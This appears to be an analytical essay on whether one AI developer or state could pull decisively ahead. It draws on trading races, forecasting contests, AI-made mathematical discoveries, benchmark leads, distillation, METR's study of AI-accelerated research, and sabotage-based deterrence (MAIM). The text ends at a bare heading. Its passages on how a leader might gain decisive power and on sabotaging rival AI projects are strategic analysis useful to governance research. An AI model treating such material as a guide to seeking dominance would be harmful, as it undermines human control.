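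The measurement covers only nine weeks in 2015 and is hard to repeat elsewhere. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found orders reaching the Chicago exchange CME within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data don't include the losers, so the paper could not confirm this.

*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) provides better recent evidence on how long opportunities last. It examines cryptocurrency traders who profit from price differences by making two trades in quick succession. On the exchange Binance, the usual delay between the two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, barely enough time for a message to travel to the exchange and back. This resembles the American result, except that the profit from each sequence of trades also fell. Profits therefore do not always stay constant, even where machines compete mainly on speed.

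The owner of the marketplace can also change who gets the gain. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a tenth of a second and process them together, so that firms must compete on price. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies another approach on blockchains, where traders can pay to have their orders handled sooner, so the fastest trader has to give up part of the gain. A machine that wins nearly every race under one set of rules might therefore earn much less under another, as long as someone else sets the rules.

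### What it costs to find a bargain

Speed races reward firms for reacting to news that everyone can see. Opportunities that a firm must first discover are different, because research costs money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) centers on this cost.

In their model, each trader can pay to learn something about what a share will be worth, or save the money and guess from the price. If nobody pays, the price contains no information, and anyone who does the research can make a large profit. As more traders pay, their trades move the price closer to the share's true value, which reveals much of what they learned to people who paid nothing. The market settles where research earns just enough to cover its cost, which leaves prices slightly wrong.

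Suppose it costs £100 to investigate whether a share is underpriced. Competition will remove pricing mistakes that would earn the finder much more than £100, but smaller ones will remain. A firm whose AI could do the same research for £1 could profit from thousands of mistakes that nobody else would bother to look for. It could keep doing so until its rivals' research became equally cheap.

This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that a more capable AI would find gains that competition has left behind. But each gain in this example is small, because a large mistake would already have been worth £100 to find. An AI could find large gains only where people can't do the research at any price, or don't know there is anything to look for.

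### Forecasters that nobody can quite beat

In 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September. In the contest, which the forecasting website Metaculus runs several times a year, people and machines predict events in the news. Another AI came second in the summer contest, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

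The machines near the top came from several developers. On August 20, shortly before the end, three different bots were first, fourth and fifth, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such systems, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

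Winning a large contest takes some luck, so comparing results on the same questions is more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the bots' average score per question. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
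| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot. But in just over a year, the bots went from clearly worse to about equal, and they may keep improving.

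Having more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. Anyone can build a forecasting bot on top of a language model, but most developers did not come close to the leaders.

The best specialized systems don't seem to stay far ahead for long. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind systems built for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found a similar level of performance on another test, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

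An AI that forecasts as well as the best people may still not make money, because a bettor has to beat the market's price. ForecastBench includes questions from betting markets and gives forecasters the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better. With so many tests, a few forecasters were bound to look good by luck, so Dominus used a stricter standard of proof. On these questions, a forecaster could have done as well as the best AI by copying the price.

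At least one machine has reportedly done much better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a startup founder's claim to have turned $35 into $2 million on the betting market Kalshi by reinvesting the winnings, which would be nearly sixteen doublings. The claim is second-hand, the founder has a product to promote, and we would be unlikely to hear about similar bots that lost their $35.

If it is true, it shows how quickly gains can compound while the stakes are small. But every bet needs somebody on the other side, and a larger bet usually gets a worse price. Another sixteen doublings would take the founder from $2 million to over $100 billion, and it is hard to imagine enough people continuing to bet against such a successful machine.

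The contests themselves offer little to reinvest. The Metaculus Cup that began in August has a prize fund of $5,000, according to Metaculus (2026).

### Hundreds of problems at once

A mathematical problem can stay open for a century, but only one group can be the first to solve it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fell into 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group deals with one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of those problems.

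Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. In *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), mathematicians advising the company describe the collection as "the beginning, not the completion".

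This is the closest anyone has come to the situation Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe, in which one AI takes many opportunities before anyone else can. OpenAI kept the model private but released the theorems it found, which anyone can use for free. The company got the credit for finding them, so other mathematicians no longer can.

### The same result, days apart

On several of the best-known problems, OpenAI was not alone.

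The refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is the clearest case of two AI systems making the same discovery independently. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies many short conditions. It held that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve the puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of choices. OpenAI refuted it on October 26, 2026 with a faster method. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to October 16. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so Anthropic's model can't have taken the main idea from that release.

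Once the result was public, others copied it quickly. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

Four weeks later, the two companies released proofs of another famous result, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. The result concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which looks much like the more familiar determinant but is far harder to calculate. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released its proof first on November 23 and OpenAI followed.

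Both companies also supplied versions that a computer could check, so OpenAI is unlikely to have started after it saw Anthropic's proof. But we can't tell from the shared release date when each company found its proof. One could have had a proof for weeks and published it only when the other was about to, so the lead in discovery might have been much longer than the few hours between the announcements.

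The factoring records of September 2026 were less independent. Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, and some widely used encryption is secure only because this is hard. The public record for one series of test numbers had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 using the company's AI agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 using Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, from PostQuantum.com, explains that both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.

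Lu and Weis factored different numbers, so Weis broke the record Lu had just set rather than repeating a discovery. Much of what they needed was available to everyone. Lu's success also gave other people a reason to try, but sixteen days is a short time to see the result, adapt the software and factor a larger number, so Weis may well have started before seeing it.

### A dispute over who was first

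The independence of such results matters because a follower that copies can keep up only while there is something to copy. In one case, the people involved disagree about how independent the results were.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

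The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

If OpenAI's account is right, two groups were separately getting close to the same result. If Buckmaster's is right, even a very small leak can help a competitor with enough computing power. Just hearing that an approach was promising would have been enough for thousands of agents to finish before the people already working on it. A lead in ideas would then be hard to keep, but the gains would go to another company with a huge number of AI agents, not to the wider field.

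Even so, OpenAI's proof left a closely related result for others to prove. Ten weeks later, on November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that blowup can happen without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

### Discoveries that were about to happen anyway

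People were making the same discoveries at the same time long before AI. Hall and Héroult found their aluminum process within months of each other. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science. He called discoveries that several people make independently *multiples*, and those that only one person makes *singletons*.

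With Elinor Barber, Merton examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three or more. In about a fifth of them, the discoveries came within a year of each other, while in about a third they were spread over ten years or more. Merton attributed multiples to researchers drawing on the same accumulated knowledge and working on the same problems, so that a discovery that becomes possible for one usually becomes possible for others.

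This should apply even more strongly to AI systems. The leading language models learn from much of the same published literature, have broadly similar designs and run on similar chips, so when one can suddenly solve a problem, another is likely to be able to solve it soon. The gaps of a few days in 2026 fit this explanation, although three or four examples are too few to show how short the gap usually is.

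Results that two companies announce together are also not a random sample, because they stand out. Other major results of 2026 each came from one company. At Anthropic, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). OpenAI determined how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size, according to Andreas Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4...*. Neither company seems to have faced a rival with the same result.

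Merton would not necessarily have counted these as singletons. He argued that many apparent singletons would have been multiples, because researchers often abandon a project when they learn that another group has finished it. We therefore can't tell whether another company would have proved the Riemann hypothesis a month later or ten years later. This makes Merton's theory hard to refute, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

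Merton's work also gives some support to those who expect a single winner, because he thought great scientists were important despite multiples. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples, and Merton found that it took 30 other scientists to make the same discoveries. Each discovery would have happened without Kelvin, but no other individual would have made all of them.

A very capable AI could be like Kelvin on a much larger scale. Suppose a thousand research groups would each solve a different problem in a year. An AI that solves all the problems in eleven months beats every group, though its lead on each problem is only a month. So the gains won't necessarily be widely shared just because somebody else would soon have made each discovery. Sharing them widely also requires a competitor that can match the leader across many fields. OpenAI and Anthropic currently seem to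 match each other in mathematics.

### Prizes that are hard to reinvest

In trading, forecasting and mathematics, a few competitors win most of the time, but usually none of them wins alone. This fits Christiano's expectations better than Bostrom's. But the comparison with a race for a decisive lead is weak in one important respect, because winning in these fields does little to make the winner more capable.

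A £2 profit doesn't make a trading firm much more capable, and winning a forecasting contest doesn't improve the winning bot. Mathematics could be different, since some results are useful for building AI. Most of a language model's computing time, for example, goes to multiplying tables of numbers. But OpenAI's result describes how the amount of computation grows for extremely large tables, and the best methods by this measure have so far been too cumbersome for the sizes people use. If a new algorithm did make AI research much cheaper, its discoverer would have a far stronger reason to keep it secret than it would with a theorem.

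The evidence also comes mostly from what winners chose to reveal. In London, researchers could identify the leading firms only because the law let them demand the exchange's records. OpenAI and Anthropic announce theorems to get credit, but they have limited who can see weaknesses they found in cryptography. A company with many useful secrets might look level with its rivals to outsiders.

A second company that keeps up with the leader might prevent the leader from getting a decisive strategic advantage, because the second company would have similar abilities to resist with. That gives the world some protection, but it does not spread the gains much beyond the leading companies. A slow trader in London loses the same money whichever of six firms is faster, and a mathematician whose problem OpenAI has solved can't publish the first proof even if Anthropic was only a day behind.

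## How long a lead in AI lasts

A rival can keep a leading AI developer in check only if it stays close behind. Outsiders can measure the gap between released models fairly well, because researchers give many of them the same tests. Outsiders know much less about the models and discoveries that developers keep to themselves.

### Six weeks in first place

Epoch AI publishes models' release dates and their scores on its Capabilities Index, so we can calculate how long each model had the highest score among those generally available.

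| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 19, 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |

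OpenAI overtook its own model again on April 23 with GPT-5.5 Pro. On average, a model stayed first for 43 days. But OpenAI led for 222 of the 259 days covered, so a company can lead for much longer than any one of its models.

The leads were so small, though, that chance could easily have changed the order. Gemini 3 Pro lost first place to a model that scored 0.7 points higher, and the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. On February 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models, and Anthropic's scored less than a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

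The leading AI models still had similar scores in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

On the testing company Artificial Analysis's own index, Google took first place on October 28 with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model available only to selected customers. Google followed it on November 18 with Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly better and about 17% cheaper per task, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon came third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Carbon's lead therefore lasted three weeks at most, or 12 days if Fable 5.2 took first place when Anthropic introduced it on November 9.

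Google's recovery is more surprising than how briefly it led. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro entered the same index in first place in February, four points ahead of the next model, but by August Google's best models were about 15 points behind, according to FutureSearch. In early September they ranked no higher than tenth, and Google still had not released a flagship model it had promised for June. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Meta's chief AI officer mocked the company with the words "gemini who?", but eight weeks later Google was first again.

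Part of that gap came from Google's release schedule. Its newest public models were small and fast, and the index compared them with its rivals' flagships. Google may have had a much better model in testing. It is also one of the richest companies in the world, so its recovery is weak evidence that a smaller developer could catch up as quickly.

### How far behind the followers are

Many followers offer *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States. In that time, first place has moved only between American companies, which fits Christiano's view that a state could pull ahead more easily than a company.

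Researchers usually express the gap as a *lag*, or how long ago the best models were at the follower's present level. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scores between two OpenAI models released in March and April 2026, so in October it was six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a somewhat shorter lag with its own cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

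| Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed models, October 2026 | Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, 2026 | AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

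There is no clear trend in how long a lead lasts. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since shrunk. But Epoch AI's measure of the lag in general ability had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025.

The estimated length of a lead depends heavily on how it is measured. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, so Kimi could be called five months behind. But Kimi also scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old, so open-weight developers took eight and a half months to beat GPT-5. *How far behind are open models* uses the second method, which makes followers look slower.

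Other comparisons measure the gap in performance rather than time. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This suggests China is catching up, but a 3% gap could represent a few weeks of progress or many months, depending on how quickly scores are rising.

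### Higher scores and better work

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in what people can do with them. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, although Astra scored three points higher on Epoch's index. None of the models reliably met Epoch's standards. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, where the closed models did their best work, so they may trail closed models by more in useful work than in test scores.

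A small lead can matter a lot on a hard task, such as the video game Slay the Spire. At the game's highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra won 20% and 17% of their games, while the other models Epoch tested won almost none. Yet these two models led Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 by only two or three points on the general index. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that a slightly worse AI can be nearly useless for a particular purpose. But it is only one game, and top human players still win about 85% of the time.

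Developers can also choose which results to publish. In July 2026, Moonshot released scores for its Kimi K3 model on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). By this count, Kimi K3 was slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Moonshot had picked the tests.

### How followers catch up

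Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with little computing power stay as close to the leaders as they do. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on answers from the leaders' models.

Epoch doubts that developers with less computing power invent faster. Testing a new idea takes computing power, and the richest developers can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with plenty of computing power have made many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

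Copying an advance is easier than making it first, even when the leader publishes only part of its method. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. But leaders learn from their followers too, by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

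If a company learned on the day a rival's new model came out exactly how it was built, the company would still be behind, because it would have to train its own. Epoch assumes that this takes about three months, during which the leader keeps working. That delay alone would explain most of the four-month lag of open-weight models.

The third approach, often called *distillation*, can save a follower a lot of work. The follower sends many questions to the rival's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

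A distilled copy of a model can be nearly as good as the original on some tests and much worse on others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with about a fifth as many active parameters, the smaller model scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, and 56% on a harder mathematics contest, compared with R1's 80%. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the leaders with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Distillation also works only on models that the follower can use.

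A rival could skip much of this work by stealing the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if companies soon built a highly advanced American model, China could probably steal the methods for training it, and maybe the model itself. Kokotajlo, who belongs to the same group, the AI Futures Project, had expected in 2019 that leaks would become only a little more common as research sped up.

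### What computing power protects

According to Epoch, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch thinks followers probably can't overcome a gap this large with clever methods alone.

The amount of computing used to train a single model matters less than one might expect. Epoch's rough estimates imply that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. xAI's Grok 4 may have taken over seven times as much computing as GPT-5, but it scored lower.

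The larger benefit of extra computing power comes before and after training. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and a developer with ten times as much can try many more ideas. It can also run more copies of its best AI to help with the research. In April, Epoch thought this help was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected it to become much more important within a few years. If it does, the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

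Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad or use smuggled chips. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is less than 3% of what Nvidia now earns in a quarter, so this route would not close a tenfold gap by itself.

### Keeping models and findings secret

A leader can make copying harder by releasing less. Rivals need access to a model to distill it, and they can't easily build on a discovery they haven't heard of.

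In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that this was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore knows METR's conclusions but not the main reasons for them.

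Developers also keep findings secret because releasing them could be dangerous. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said on December 5 that they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They see no immediate threat to the public.

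A secret weakness in encryption could be very valuable to whoever knew of it, since it might let them read other people's messages. In this case, two competing companies had both found weaknesses and told the government about them. Secrecy kept the findings from almost everyone else but gave neither company an obvious lead over the other. A company that found such a weakness and told nobody would be more worrying, but outsiders would probably not hear about it.

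### Is AI speeding up its makers' research?

A lead of a few months would matter more if the leader's AI made its research much faster than its rivals'. METR's study is the most detailed evidence on this. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on the company's models, computing power and staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

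The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration.

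Anthropic said in its share-sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to roughly double the fastest earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. She works for METR but did not take part in the study.

The evidence from other companies is mixed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well the company's models predict text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a remarkable acceleration in the graph over roughly the past year, but the graph alone doesn't show how much of that acceleration came from AI.

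In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in its organization. In an interview published on November 29, however, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless AI became much more helpful within a few weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard.

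If Anthropic alone were progressing twice as fast, then after a year it should be a year ahead of any rival it started level with. Public scores don't show such a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch's index in October, and Google briefly took first place on the other index that month. So the other companies may have sped up as well, METR's estimate may be too high, or Anthropic may have much better models that it has not released.

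### Forecasts based on one company

Lifland and colleagues treat METR's estimate as a reason to expect very rapid progress. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They use this figure to forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

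They extended several recent trends into the future. They also ran their existing model of AI progress under many different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Runs of the model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's judgment about which research to try | July or September 2027 |
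| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only an even chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

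The earliest date in the table is the least convincing. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a 1.7-fold speed-up by now had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the rare runs that match that speed-up is reasonable if the model is basically right, but their rarity is also evidence that the model is wrong. The forecasters looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later.

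The other methods support the general picture more than any exact date. They all assume recent trends will continue, and several rely on figures from Anthropic. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but its evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and choosing a good research direction may be harder to automate.

### What six weeks are worth

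On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

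Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying a company's model will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research will continue. Its staff can use their best existing model to look for better methods, and the delayed model can then benefit from what they find. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than this estimate.

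Stopping a company from using its newest AI for research would make more difference. Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its AI's abilities. Lifland estimates that if developers did this throughout a takeoff, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Even during the wait, research would continue with a model that was only slightly worse.

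The estimate of two to three days depends on how much research continues during the delay, not on how close Anthropic's rivals are, so it would presumably be small even if Anthropic had no rivals. Amodei's remark and the public rankings are better evidence of how close they are. The average model in the first table stayed on top for almost exactly six weeks, so a six-week delay could easily drop Anthropic out of first place. Yet if Lifland is right, the delay would set its research back by only a few days.

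The ranking of released models can therefore change a lot while the developers' real positions hardly change. It also leaves out any models that developers use only for their own research. METR's staff saw performance data for some unreleased models at Anthropic but did not have unrestricted access to the models. Nobody has published a comparison of the leading companies' internal models. The best public clue is still that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other, partly using unreleased models.

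## Whether rivals and governments would stop a leader

Most of the economic arguments for a decisive lead assume that the followers keep competing peacefully while the leader pulls ahead. But a government that feared domination could instead attack the leader's AI project, join with others against it, or take it over.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. This is probably the closest any state has come to holding a decisive lead for a few years and then losing it.

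The United States did not get its way even in Europe while it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union brought communist governments to power in neighboring countries and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948. The United States responded with an airlift. One reason for its caution was the small size of its arsenal, which held 13 weapons in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures the government released decades later.

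American leaders also had reasons not to use their nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organization, told Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that they did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. They also did not want another war or to look like the aggressor. But some people favored an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive strike.

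Winter-Levy concludes from this that states often don't use all the power they have. Kokotajlo focuses more on how long the lead lasted despite Soviet spying. Bostrom attributes the restraint to human motives that an AI might not share. These readings are compatible, but the case provides little evidence about a lead in everything at once. The United States had one new weapon and would have had to deliver it with ordinary bombers that Soviet fighters could shoot down.

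### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would not wait to find out whether a leader in AI would be as restrained as the United States was in 1945. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had AI far better than people at nearly everything could dominate the others, and might even be able to disarm their nuclear forces.
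2. Its rivals could not trust any promise that it wouldn't.
3. They could wreck its AI project, because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centers and fragile chip supply chains, and the companies' security is poor.
4. Each state would therefore hold back, since a bid for dominance would cost it the project and might start a war.

They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, rivals act before the leader succeeds. They would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

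States have sabotaged other countries' nuclear programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea still got the bomb. In all three cases, the saboteurs were ahead in nuclear technology or allied with a country that was, whereas MAIM requires followers to sabotage a leader.

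### Seeing it in time

Rivals can sabotage a bid for dominance only if they notice it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they would. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leaves no visible trace. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although they had good reason to be watching.

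Mistakes in the other direction could be just as dangerous. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They might then attack a harmless project. If each side expects the other to make such mistakes, each has a reason to attack first.

The evidence from Anthropic suggests this judgment would be hard. Even METR's staff, who worked inside the company with its cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less access than they did.

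Rivals and governments may also have too little time to stop a leader. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that states could not monitor the proposed limits and might be unable to stop a rival's progress by sabotage. He thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections give months to years. Kokotajlo's guess is between a few months and a year. That might be enough time for a government that had already prepared an attack, but not for one that first debated whether the danger was real.

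### Believing the threat

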